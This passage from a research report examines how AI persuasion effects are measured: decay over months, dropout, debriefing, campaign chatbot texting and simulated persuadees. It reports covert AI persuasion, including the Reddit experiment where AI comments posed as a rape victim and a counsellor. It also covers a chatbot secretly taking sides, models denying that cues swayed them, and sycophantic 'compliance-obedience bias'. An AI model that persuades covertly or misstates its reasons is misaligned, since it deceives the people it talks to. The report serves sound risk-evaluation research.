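| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK politics | About 10 months | 14% retained |

The topic may explain part of this variation. People keep hearing about party politics from both sides, but someone who has stopped believing a conspiracy theory may not hear a good reply to the AI's rebuttal. Nobody has tested this by varying the topic while keeping the model, questions and delay the same.

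### Why two measurements don't fix a curve

An immediate score and a score ten months later are compatible with many paths between them. The simplest assumption is that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every month. If r is the share that survives each month, then

12.9 × r¹⁰ = 1.9, so r = (1.9 / 12.9)^(1/10) ≈ 0.83.

This implies that 83% of the effect, or 10.7 points, remains after one month. The 2025 experiments found that only about 39% remained, which would be 5 points. A campaign that talked to voters a month before an election and relied on the smooth curve would expect twice the effect it was likely to get.

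Both results fit a path that drops quickly and then levels off. If 61% of the effect disappears in the first month, the rest has to shrink by only about 10% a month to reach 15% of the original effect after ten months. This is a rough reconstruction, because the two studies used different models and participants, and the ten-month figure includes people who returned after only five. The conspiracy results fit neither path. Only a study that measures the effect at several delays can show how it changes over time.

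### An effect that seems to grow

Teng and colleagues in Hong Kong report that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements grew stronger over two weeks. Their 53 participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of these acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings and four with a neutral one. Forty-seven returned after 14 to 16 days.

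The claim that the effects grew is based on standardised effect sizes, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.6 immediately and from about 1.0 to more than 2 at follow-up. But when the researchers compared the immediate and later ratings directly, they found no significant difference.

The control scenarios also cast doubt on the growth. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, then to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings of the control scenarios went from 5.58 to 5.55 to 5.38. The effect net of the control is therefore

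right after: (6.98 − 7.48) − (5.55 − 5.58) = −0.47

two weeks later: (6.81 − 7.48) − (5.38 − 5.58) = −0.47.

There was no clear growth. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the net effect rose from 1.25 to 1.52 points, but that comparison included only 26 people and the change could easily be chance.

The chatbot argued for leniency with people who gave high ratings and for strictness with people who gave low ones, so regression to the mean could look like persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for this and report that it doesn't explain their results. Such a check has to allow for time, because people may remember their first answer for ten minutes but not for two weeks. Suppose ratings average 6, and their reliability is 0.9 within a session and 0.8 over two weeks. Without any persuasion, someone who starts at 7.5 should then score 7.35 in the same session and 7.20 two weeks later,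 so the drift doubles from 0.15 to 0.30 points.

The study provides stronger evidence that an effect can last two weeks than that it grows. A larger version should randomly assign which side the chatbot argues, so that people with the same starting score hear opposite arguments.

### People who don't come back

Dropout can also create a sleeper effect or hide a backlash. Suppose a chatbot moves 900 people 5 points towards its position and 100 people 15 points away, for an average effect of +3. None of them changes again. If 60% of the first group answer the follow-up but only 20% of the second, the average among those who return is

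(540 × 5 − 20 × 15) / 560 ≈ +4.3.

The effect seems to have grown by almost half because the people who reacted badly are missing.

A similar dropout rate between surveys doesn't rule this out. In the prejudice study by Crabtree and colleagues, 58% of the treated group and 56% of the control group who finished the first survey didn't complete the second. But 12.2% of the treated group had left during the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the control group, probably in part because the conversation took longer. Overall, 37% of the people assigned to the treated group and 43% of those assigned to the control group completed the follow-up.

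Researchers can weight the people who return to resemble those who left, but this corrects only for measured characteristics. To calculate *Lee bounds*, the researcher removes the surplus respondents from the group with the higher response rate, once from the top of the distribution and once from the bottom, and estimates the effect each time. The method assumes that the conversation doesn't make some people more likely to respond and others less likely. With response rates of 43% and 37%, the surplus is about 15% of the control respondents. Removing that many from one end of the 100-point warmth scale would shift the control average by roughly 8 points, before any adjustment for earlier answers. That shift is larger than the effect itself, so a backfire remains possible in the worst case.

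The ten-month follow-up is more convincing on this point. Return rates in the policy experiments did not differ between people who had talked to AI and people who had talked to humans, and AI's lead remained under weighting and bounds.

The control group should get the same invitations, reminders and payment as everyone else. The invitation shouldn't mention the chatbot, because mentioning it could put off people who disliked it and remind others of its arguments. Control participants who had no conversation are especially likely to respond differently, so giving them a neutral chat helps here too.

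### Debriefing and learning about manipulation

A debrief straight after the conversation can erase the effect the follow-up is supposed to measure. If a chatbot raises belief in a false claim by 12 points and the debrief removes all 12, a score of zero a month later shows only that the correction lasted. When Costello and colleagues corrected a chatbot's conspiracy claims in 2026, the corrections reversed its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues also debriefed people in the first session of their 2025 experiments, so the one-month result includes any effect of the debrief.

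OpenAI debriefed people with audio clips for the opposing side only after they had finished the one-week survey. This delay gives a cleaner measurement but leaves people under the influence of one-sided persuasion for a week. It is easier to justify for honest arguments about tax policy than for false medical claims. If a model might invent facts, the tester should correct any false claims at once, even though the follow-up can then no longer show how long the false belief would have lasted.

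For honest arguments, a tester could randomly give half of each group the debrief immediately and half after the follow-up. If the effect after a month is 2 points with an early debrief and 5 with a late one, the early debrief reduced the effect by 3 points. The neutral group also needs both early and late debriefs, because an explanation of how chatbots persuade people might change opinions or trust.

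Learning about manipulation may affect people differently later than it does at first. In the shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, some people gave up their book straight after learning that it was sponsored. The disclosure came after the sales pitch, as in the studies where Kumkale and Albarracín found the clearest sleeper effect. People may therefore reject an argument when they discover the manipulation, then gradually find it more convincing over the next few weeks. They may also become angrier after telling their friends about it. We don't yet know which is more common with AI.

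A tester could re-contact people after a month and tell a randomly chosen half that the chatbot had concealed its purpose. The tester would then measure both groups' opinions, trust and willingness to talk to a chatbot again, that day and several weeks later, before debriefing the other half.

### Repeated conversations

Most people who use chatbots talk to them more than once, and how much the effects add up depends on how they decay. Suppose someone has four monthly conversations, each with an initial effect of 10 points, and answers a survey a month after the last one. If 83% of each effect remains from one month to the next, the total is about 25 points. If each effect follows the path that drops fast and levels off, the total is about 13.

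Both totals assume that later conversations work as well as the first, which may be wrong. In *When large language models are more persuasive than incentivized humans, and why* (Schoenegger et al., 2026), AI and human persuaders tried to influence people's answers in a quiz, and AI's advantage shrank as the interactions went on. People may have got used to the model's style or noticed that some of its advice was bad, and either could happen over weeks of ordinary use.

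Repetition can also have side effects that don't appear in a single session. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged whether information was true or false with a chatbot's help over four weeks. The chatbot improved their accuracy while they were using it, and its persuasive effect may have grown. But when they judged new items without it later in the same session, they did worse each week. Their scores at the start of each session didn't show the same decline, so they seem to have partly recovered between sessions.

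The timing of the survey matters in follow-up studies. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) tested talking avatars, including a beluga whale, that encouraged people to choose sustainable products. About two months later, 287 people returned for a second session, and the researchers measured their attitudes and choices before it began. Measuring afterwards would have mixed any lasting effect of the first session with the effect of the second. The beluga group showed the clearest difference from the control group at follow-up, though direct tests did not show that the beluga was more effective than every other avatar.

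*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversational turns, records persuasion session by session, so researchers can look for patterns across repeated conversations. But people who come back are probably those who enjoyed the earlier conversations. To measure the effect of repetition, a tester has to randomly offer people either one conversation or several, then compare the two full groups, including people who stopped early.

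### A follow-up schedule

No single follow-up delay suits every purpose in a test of political or health persuasion, but the following schedule covers the main possibilities.

| When | What to measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right after | Opinion, then reactions to the chatbot | Gives the starting point for retention |
| One week | Opinion and trust | Catches a rapid early loss |
| One month | Opinion, trust, and memory of the arguments and source | Shows whether decay is slowing, or distrust has faded |
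| Three months | Opinion and related behaviour | Separates levelling off from continued decay |
| The vote or decision, or after 6 to 12 months | Opinion and behaviour | Measures the outcome in the threat model |

Repeated surveys can keep an issue in people's minds, so a random part of each group should skip the earlier follow-ups and answer only a later one. In Gillig and Greenwald's study, the opinions of people who answered only after the delay closely matched those of people who had answered twice. Another useful model is *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, which exposed people to misinformation immediately, about 10 days or about 30 days after a protective message, and repeated the message to some of them at 10 days.

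To measure retention, the tester should compare the immediate and later effects using only the people who returned for the follow-up, and give a confidence interval for each effect. If the immediate effect is close to zero, the tester should report the two effects separately, because a rise from 0.5 to 1.5 points would otherwise appear as 300% retention.

Detecting late effects takes far larger samples than detecting immediate ones. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points and first and last ratings correlate at 0.6, detecting an effect of 12.9 points with 80% power takes about 40 people per group. Detecting 1.9 points takes about 1,700 per group at follow-up, or about 2,900 per group at the start if 60% return. A tester who can't recruit that many people for every delay should keep the one-month survey and the one closest to the decision that matters.

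## Testing whether people listen at all outside the laboratory

Most experiments on AI persuasion use paid participants, which removes two of the easiest ways to resist a persuader: ignoring the message and leaving. A voter can delete a text from an unknown number unread or stop after one reply, but a survey participant has already agreed to read what comes next and usually wants the fee. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* calls this "enforced exposure".

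Money doesn't fully explain why participants stay, though. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues let people leave after two turns and still collect a fixed fee, yet the persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Many people evidently find an argument with an AI interesting once it has started, but we can't tell from this how many would have started one if a survey hadn't asked them to.

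*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory tests mostly measure acceptance. If a message moves its readers by 10 percentage points, but only 2% of people read it and the rest don't react, the average effect is 0.2 points.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that takes sides

The best evidence on ordinary chatbot use comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

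Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Comparing the hidden persuader with the unmodified chatbot shows how much an operator would gain by secretly taking a side on this policy. The comparison includes people who never mentioned the subject, so it accounts for limited reach. The estimated gain was tiny. If the three groups were equal in size and people's first and last ratings correlated at 0.7, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.06 standard deviations either side of the estimate. That interval would include zero and a slight backfire, but nothing close to 0.36.

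The open conversation shows that people could be persuaded on this policy, so stubbornness about the subject doesn't explain the weak result. But comparing the open conversation with the hidden persuader can't isolate the effect of concealment, because the two groups differed in how many people heard any argument and how much of it they heard. The open conversation also came after the weeks of ordinary use, so its effect probably had less time to fade.

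A little arithmetic shows how much depends on reach. If the policy came up for a share *s* of the people with the hidden persuader, and the others were unaffected, then

effect on people who heard the arguments = 0.034 / *s*.

If the policy came up for 10% of people, the hidden arguments moved those people by 0.34 standard deviations, almost as much as the open conversation did, but if it came up for everyone, the arguments barely worked. The first possibility would be worrying for subjects that users often raise, such as the candidates in the last weeks before an election.

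A tester can distinguish these cases by recording who raises the subject in both the hidden and unmodified groups. If the two chatbots behave identically until then, the people who raise it should be similar in both groups, and the difference in their later attitudes is the effect of the hidden arguments.

Other experiments suggest that openness itself did not make the single conversation so effective. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 1,500 UK adults, found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. The shopping chatbot was also less persuasive when Salvi and colleagues told it to hide its aim, but it promoted its products less vigorously in that case. The most likely advantage of an open conversation is that the model can argue directly and at length. To test that, a researcher could randomly vary whether the chatbot announces its aim, whether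 it raises the subject itself, and how many conversations it spends on the subject.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. That conclusion follows when an operator is promoting a policy that people seldom discuss, but it is less certain when the operator can push many positions at once, on whatever subjects users bring up.

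### How many voters reply to a campaign's chatbot

In the 2026 US midterm elections, some campaigns used AI to hold text-message conversations with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one of them, the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the Republican strategist Eric Wilson says that a human nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. So the AI's conversational skill doesn't help get that first reply.

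*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites the most pessimistic midterm figure, a CBS report that 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted responded to its chatbots. The table compares this figure with others from the texting firm Vector Political and from a Wisconsin judicial election, which was not a midterm contest.

| Source of the figure | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
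| One midterm campaign, cited by Tadepalli | Targeted voters who responded | 1.7% |
| Vector Political, general estimate | People who respond to texts | 5–10% |
| Vector Political, 2.5 million texts | Conversations per text sent | about 0.8–1.2% |
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin | Recipients who responded | about 0.9% |

Vector Political's two figures could both be correct, because the firm may text the same person several times and a reply may be too short to count as a conversation. The Wisconsin group, Defend Our Courts, told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people it identified as undecided, and that over 10,000 responded. Its message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant. We don't know whether this put people off, because nobody has compared the message with an otherwise identical one from a human.

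A reply also involves much less engagement than a nine-minute conversation. Vector Political told NPR that 10–20% of the people who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts. Some replies are presumably requests to stop, so a campaign that reports only its response rate could count angry people as engaged.

### Counting everyone the campaign contacts

*Analysis by assignment*, which medical researchers call intention-to-treat analysis, keeps everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they read the message, reply or finish the conversation. A campaign would compare all the voters it randomly chose to text with all those it randomly chose not to text. Comparing people who replied with people who didn't would lose the benefit of random assignment.

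Here is an invented example. A campaign texts 1,000,000 people, and 1.7% of them, or 17,000, reply. Among those who reply, support for the candidate ends up 12 percentage points higher than it would have been without the text:

17,000 × 0.12 = 2,040 supporters gained.

If the text has no effect on anyone else, the campaign is ahead by 2,040. But suppose that it slightly annoys the other 983,000 people, and their support falls by 0.2 points:

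983,000 × 0.002 = 1,966 supporters lost.

The campaign has gained 74 supporters from a million texts. Its own records would make the result look much better, because they contain 17,000 conversations that went well and no data on the people who didn't reply.

The result is sensitive to the reply rate. The next table keeps the same two effects and changes only the share who reply.

| Share who reply | Supporters gained | Supporters lost | Net change |
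|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 1,080 | 1,982 | −902 |
| 1.7% | 2,040 | 1,966 | +74 |
| 5% | 6,000 | 1,900 | +4,100 |

At the Wisconsin reply rate, the campaign would lose support overall. The 12-point gain is also generous, because it is similar to what AI achieves in full laboratory conversations. If only 15% of the 17,000 people who reply stay long enough to be persuaded, the campaign gains 306 supporters instead of 2,040.

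Nobody knows whether the real effect on silent recipients is −0.2 points, zero or slightly positive. With support near 50%, detecting a difference of 0.2 points with 80% power takes about 980,000 people in each group. Researchers would need to know the preference of every one of them, but few would answer a survey. To measure turnout, researchers can instead use US public records of who voted. To measure vote choice, they can randomly assign whole voting districts and compare the official results, although this takes many districts because results vary so much between them.

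The effect on people who do reply takes far fewer texts to measure. The campaign sends everyone the same neutral opening, such as a question about whether they have a minute to talk. When someone replies, a computer randomly assigns that person either a persuasive conversation or one about an unrelated subject. The comparison is fair because everyone in both groups had already replied before being assigned. Detecting a 12-point effect takes about 270 people per group. At a reply rate of 1.7%, the campaign would have to text about 32,000 people to fill both groups, or more if some skip the final survey.

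This design can't detect harm to people who never reply, because it doesn't follow them. A complete test needs a third group that the campaign never contacts. If that group is too small to reveal a 0.2-point loss, the tester can at least report how large a loss would cancel the gain. In the example, that loss is 2,040 / 983,000, or about 0.21 points.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Sometimes the strongest reaction comes from people who were never asked for an opinion. The clearest case is an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters publicly award a "delta" to the writer of a reply that changes their view.

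Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from a set of accounts without telling anyone in the community. Some comments were written under false identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used a second model to guess the original poster's age, gender, politics and other characteristics from earlier posts. In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI's comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments.

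This setting avoided the problem of paying participants for their attention, since posters could ignore any comment. But they had asked strangers to change their minds, which makes them far more receptive than a voter who gets an unexpected text. Deltas, like the flip rates in Google DeepMind's study, record only successes, so they can't show when an attempt backfires. The comparison with humans wasn't randomized, because people choose which posts to answer.

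The backlash began when the community's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. They complained to the university that the researchers had broken the community's rules on undisclosed AI and had experimented on people without consent. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer said the company would make formal legal demands. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter ethical review, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

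Almost all of this anger was directed at the researchers, the university and the platform, not at the opinions the comments had argued for. Many of the complaints came from community members who had never talked with the AI. A follow-up survey of the posters' opinions might have found no backfire. Researchers who test a hidden persuader therefore need to consider who would be blamed if people found out, and measure the effects on those people and organisations too.

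### Whether laboratory results mislead

Tadepalli accepts that AI persuades people better than expert humans do in experiments, but argues that the experiments measure "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the AI as trustworthy by default. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to reach people who aren't listening. Tadepalli reasons that if AI could do that, its influence should be visible by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency has access to it.

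The evidence that AI persuasion has no effect outside the laboratory is mixed in quality. US campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Tadepalli expected that if the advertisements were persuasive, polls would partly miss a late swing and Republicans would beat their polls. Instead, polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

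However, election results are an imprecise test, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements and polls can miss for many other reasons. Even if it annoyed nobody, the text campaign in the example above would change support by only 0.2 points among the people it contacted, a twentieth of the polling error. An advertisement is also a one-way message, whereas the most impressive laboratory results come from conversations.

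Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations is more directly about reach. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models documented five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Several replied to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying. This supports the claim that getting an audience is hard, but it doesn't show how the few real readers reacted.

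Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object to the same kind of experiment for a different reason. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, they argue that trials comparing attitudes before and after one session treat persuasion as a response to a fixed stimulus, even though a conversation is not fixed. People also bring their own ideas of what the chatbot is, so one person may take it for an expert and another for a company spokesman reading from a script.

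In transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, resistance was central to the conversations of the participants most invested in a theory. Some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." People might well resist more when they encounter a chatbot in an unfamiliar app or in a text from a campaign they dislike.

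Wardle and colleagues want to keep randomised trials, and they are right to, because transcripts can't replace a control group. They note that some forms of persuasion, such as motivational interviewing, have worked in real-world settings as well as controlled ones. Their criticism is best read as a case for trials that also include longer observation, transcripts, and questions about who people think they are talking to.

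A more serious reply to Tadepalli is that people increasingly seek out chatbots themselves. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes language models as increasingly replacing search engines, and *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »* (Badouard, 2026) reports that millions of people in France question a chatbot every day. Someone who asks a chatbot which candidate has the better housing policy is already paying attention. The concern is then whoever controls the chatbot, rather than a campaign trying to get a reply to a text.

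Kalla's experiment is the closest test of that situation, and its small effect supports Tadepalli's view. But small effects can matter if enough people experience them. If 10 million voters used a chatbot that moved support by 1 percentage point, a net 100,000 of them would change sides, which could decide a close election. This assumes that the true effect is not zero, that it applies to votes as well as policy opinions, and that no rival chatbot pushes voters the other way.

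In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) rates current AI as a persuader between professional and peak human level in laboratory settings, but between the median person and a professional in the real world. One reason is that people in persuasion-heavy industries have adopted AI at about the normal rate for office jobs, far more slowly than software engineers have. Linch still expects AI's persuasive ability to grow and become dangerous.

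The field evidence supports Tadepalli's point about attention much better than it supports any claim that AI's arguments stop working outside a survey. Kalla's participants moved by 21 points on the yes-or-no question once they had an open conversation. To estimate the effect of uninvited texts, researchers have to multiply the laboratory effect by a very small reply rate. For a chatbot that people consult by choice, the estimate depends on how often the disputed subject comes up, which is still unknown.

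### What to record when people leave

Most people ignore most messages, so ignoring one isn't a sign of hostility. Asking the sender to stop or reporting the message is a much clearer sign. A field test should record ignored messages, requests to stop and reports separately, for everyone assigned to each group.

| Measure | How to count it | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | People who received the message and never answered | Treating silence as either indifference or anger |
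| Early exit | The turn and time at which each person stopped replying | Counting people who simply ran out of time |
| Opt-out | Requests to stop, in any wording, and blocked or unsubscribed contacts | Recording "stop" as a reply |
| Complaint | Reports of spam, and complaints to the sender, platform, university or regulator | Counting one angry person several times |
| Later avoidance | Refusing another message, deleting the app or not answering the follow-up survey | Leaving these people out of the analysis |

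The tester should save the last message before each early exit and compare it with messages after which people stayed, to look for what drives people away. Any difference would only suggest a cause, because people who are already close to leaving may prompt the AI to write different messages. The tester could check a suspected cause, such as a second request for support after a refusal, by randomly varying whether the AI makes that request.

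To measure opt-outs, the tester needs a comparison group that also gets a text, because people who are never texted can't ask the campaign to stop. That group should get a neutral text from the same sender, such as a reminder of the election date. Suppose 30 in every 1,000 people opt out after the persuasive text and 22 after the reminder. Most of the opt-outs then come from being texted at all, and the persuasive content adds 8 per 1,000. Stefanie Party, a voter in Cleveland, might have opted out after either text, since she told NPR that political texts, sometimes five a day, made her "super, super annoyed".

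Detecting that difference of 8 per 1,000 takes about 6,200 people per group, while detecting the 0.2-point loss of support takes 980,000. Opt-outs are therefore a practical early warning, although a person can refuse further texts and still vote for the candidate. Refusals of the follow-up survey are worth counting too, because the Obama campaign's visits in Wisconsin left infrequent voters less willing to answer a survey.

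Complaints are rarer, so the tester should collect them for several weeks and read them instead of relying on a rate. The tester should label each complaint by whether it targets the argument, the use of AI, the sender, or the research itself. For people who do answer a survey, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* provides separate scales for anger, the acceptability of the campaign, and a penalty against its sponsor. The results should also include complaints from people who never received a message, such as moderators and relatives.

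Before sending any messages, the tester should get the platform's permission, decide how many complaints or opt-outs will stop the test, and name someone outside the team who can stop it.

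## Whether simulated people can reveal backfire

Some backfires are too small to detect with any affordable number of participants. In the text-message example, finding a 0.2-point loss of support took 980,000 people per group. Developers would like to replace some participants with *simulated persuadees*, language models that play the person being persuaded. Simulated conversations are cheap and deceive nobody, thousands can run overnight, and a developer can repeat the test whenever a new model comes out. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind added simulated conversations to their human experiments partly because they could tell the persuader to behave more adversarially than was acceptable with real participants.

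Simulation could reveal individual backfire, but only if the model reacts as people do. A researcher can run the same simulated person twice from the same starting point, once with a persuasive conversation and once with a chat about travel, and compare the two ratings, which no human study can do. Because a model's replies vary at random, each version needs many runs.

### How an automated test works

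The tester might tell one model to play a 58-year-old nurse whose support for lowering the voting age to 16 is 30 out of 100, and another to argue for the policy for five turns. The "nurse" then gives a new rating, and the score is the change from the first rating.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) also write resistance into the profile. PersuArena, their test environment, has 120 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and personal relationships. Each persuadee has one of four hidden reasons to resist, such as a firm belief or a dislike of pressure. Its instructions make it more resistant when the persuader is pushy, and permanently resistant to any strategy the persuader has used more than twice without progress. Conversations last up to ten turns and end in acceptance, conditional acceptance, rejection or no decision.

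The rules draw on psychological theories, including Brehm's, but the researchers chose details such as the limit of two. If a pushy persuader fails in PersuArena, that mostly confirms that the persuadee followed its instructions. The results also depend on which model plays the persuadee. When GPT-5.6 Luna played the part, the same persuader won full acceptance in 75% of conversations, but the rate was only 52% when Qwen3-14B played it and 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers don't claim that PersuArena simulates people with human-level accuracy.

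### Low backfire with a simulated voter

Liu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory counted backfires in the February 2026 version of their risk report. Ten recent models each tried to reverse the opinion of a simulated voter, who rated its support for a statement from 1 to 10 before and after discussing it with the model for several turns. A shift towards the model's side counted as success, no shift as no effect, and a shift away as backfire. Success rates ranged from 82.2% to 98.8%, and the team describes backfire as consistently low. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 98.8% of conversations, so their backfire rates can't have exceeded 1.2%.

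The report also includes a voting test, in which the voter can only support or oppose a proposal. Success rates ranged from 65.3% to 94.4%, but like other yes-or-no measures, the test provides little information about backfire.

All ten models faced the same voter, so the voter's behavior affects every result. In the first version of the test, from July 2025, Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the voter and gave it starting opinions that matched the distribution among real people. They also ran the test on 8,913 human participants. The table shows how often nine persuaders succeeded with o4-mini and with the human participants.

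| Persuader | Success with people | Success with the simulated voter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.1% | 93.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4% | 85.6% |
| o4-mini | 54.3% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2% | 61.8% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.1% | 49.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4 failed to persuade the simulated voter in only 6.3% of conversations, so at most 6.3% can have backfired. When it talked to real people, about 15% moved away from its position, the lowest share for any persuader. About 28% of the people who talked to Qwen2.5-72B moved away from its position. The same persuaders talked to both audiences, so their skill can't explain the gap between simulated and real people.

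The human figures aren't true backfire rates, however, because the study had no control group. A model that can still read its first rating may also answer more consistently than a person. Random inconsistency in people's ratings makes some successes look like failures, so it could explain part of the gap in success rates too.

Average shifts would help here because random errors tend to cancel out, but the published averages seem to leave out the failures. For Qwen2.5-72B, the reported average human shift is 1.83 points, with a standard deviation of 1.42. If 41% of people moved towards the model and 28% moved away by at least a point, an average of 1.83 over everyone would require a standard deviation of at least 2.8.

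Liu and colleagues conclude that language models can't directly replace people, though they see a similar trend across persuaders in both tests. The similarity is only moderate, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 across the nine models. GPT-4o came second with the simulated voter but second to last with people.

The low backfire in 2026 is therefore probably due in large part to an agreeable simulated voter. Newer models may also persuade better, but the update had no new human participants, so we can't tell how much better. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute how easily models change their answers to a "compliance-obedience bias", which they say arises because training rewards models for pleasing users and gives them the personality of a helpful assistant. Other models might be even more agreeable voters than o4-mini, which was among the most resistant to persuasion in *Reasoning or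 Rambling?* (2025).

To make models harder to sway, Liu and colleagues trained a version called Backfire-R1. They took 9,566 records of human behaviour and had GPT-4o add personality descriptions and reasoning about how each person resisted persuasion. A model first learned to imitate these examples. It then practised against persuaders and received rewards for keeping its position on topics it strongly supported or opposed. Training cut the average shift by about 60% for a small Qwen model and 49% for a larger one. (The report gives 62% for the small model, but the shifts it lists for the eight persuaders imply 60%.)

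Backfire-R1 is mainly a defence for AI agents. Its training rewards standing firm, whether or not a person would do so in the same conversation. It also shows that developers can train a voter to be more or less resistant, which is another reason not to treat a simulated backfire rate as a fact about the persuader.

### When a model moves against a cue

Language models can also move away from the option a prompt favours. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, had models from five families choose which of two groups to save from death. The models chose with and without a cue favouring one group, such as a claim that survey respondents preferred saving it. Among the statistically significant effects, 17.7% went against the cue, compared with 10.5% on BBQ, a test of social bias, and 0.2% on a set of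 everyday dilemmas.

The researchers then asked the models whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78% of the significant backfire trials, the model identified the cue but denied that it had affected the choice.

The audit measured neither anger nor negative thoughts, so calling this reactance would be a mistake. The pattern also fits the theory poorly. Reactance should grow with pressure, but the cues that backfired most often were survey results and weak hearsay ("I think I heard somewhere"). A model's denial isn't evidence of hidden resentment, since its explanation of a choice is also generated text and may not reflect how it made the choice.

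The reactions also varied widely between models. With reasoning switched off, 73% of GPT-5.2's significant effects on BBQ went against the cue, while DeepSeek's almost never did. One possible cause is training that discourages models from favouring a social group on request, though the audit didn't test this. A tester who used GPT-5.2 as the voter might find backfire on such questions even if people would show none.

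### A simulator that keeps track of beliefs

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tried to build a more realistic simulated persuadee in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They first had people rate a claim before a conversation with GPT-5, after each of its messages and at the end. In their main comparison of 171 people, GPT-5 was persuasive in both text and speech, although only nine people were in the control group. The researchers also traced the ratings of 84 people through the conversation. Of these, 44 barely changed their ratings, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then moved part of the way back.

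The simulator represents a person's views as a *Bayesian network*, a set of linked beliefs, each with a probability. For example, the belief that social media make people stupid might depend partly on the belief that short videos reduce attention spans. When a message arrives, a language model splits it into separate claims and estimates which beliefs each claim supports and how strongly. A formula then adjusts the probabilities, and a language model writes a reply that matches them.

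An ordinary simulated persuadee, with no such network, was oddly susceptible to repetition. When the persuader just repeated every turn that the claim was true (or false), the persuadee's belief moved 7.6 points more on a 100-point scale than it did under GPT-5's arguments. In one case it moved 89 points after repetition and less than one point after real arguments. The network-based persuadee moved 6.9 points less under repetition than under GPT-5's arguments. In a ranking of six persuaders, five of them frontier models, repetition came second with the ordinary persuadee and last with the network-based one. Moore and colleagues assume that repetition wouldn't persuade people, which seems reasonable over four turns.

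Evidence that the network behaves like a person is more limited. A language model acting as judge rated its conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80.0 for real conversations and 64.7 for the ordinary persuadee's. In a stricter test, the researchers started each simulator with a real participant's beliefs and compared the outcome with that of another participant who had started with similar beliefs. The average error was 0.143 for the network, 0.145 for the ordinary persuadee and 0.151 when one real participant's outcome was used to predict another's. The researchers treat these small gaps as a pilot result.

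Every simulator did better than a real person, but this kind of test favours predictions close to the average. If changes in opinion follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, predicting the average change for everyone gives a typical error of 0.80σ, while using the change in another randomly chosen person gives 1.13σ. A simulator could therefore beat a real person without ever producing a backfire. The network also does not model trust or threats to a person's identity, which are among the likelier causes of backfire.

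### Other comparisons with real people

A simulator can match people's average rate of agreement and still rank persuaders wrongly. In *DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026), AI operators tried to persuade residents to leave home during a wildfire. Across three kinds of operator, 74% of residents agreed to leave, whether a model or a person played them. A plain language model did best with simulated residents (81%) but came second with people (74%). A system that switched persuasion styles did worst with simulated residents (63%) but best with people (79%). Each method had only 27 simulated conversations, so the reversal could be chance, and the people were also role-playing.

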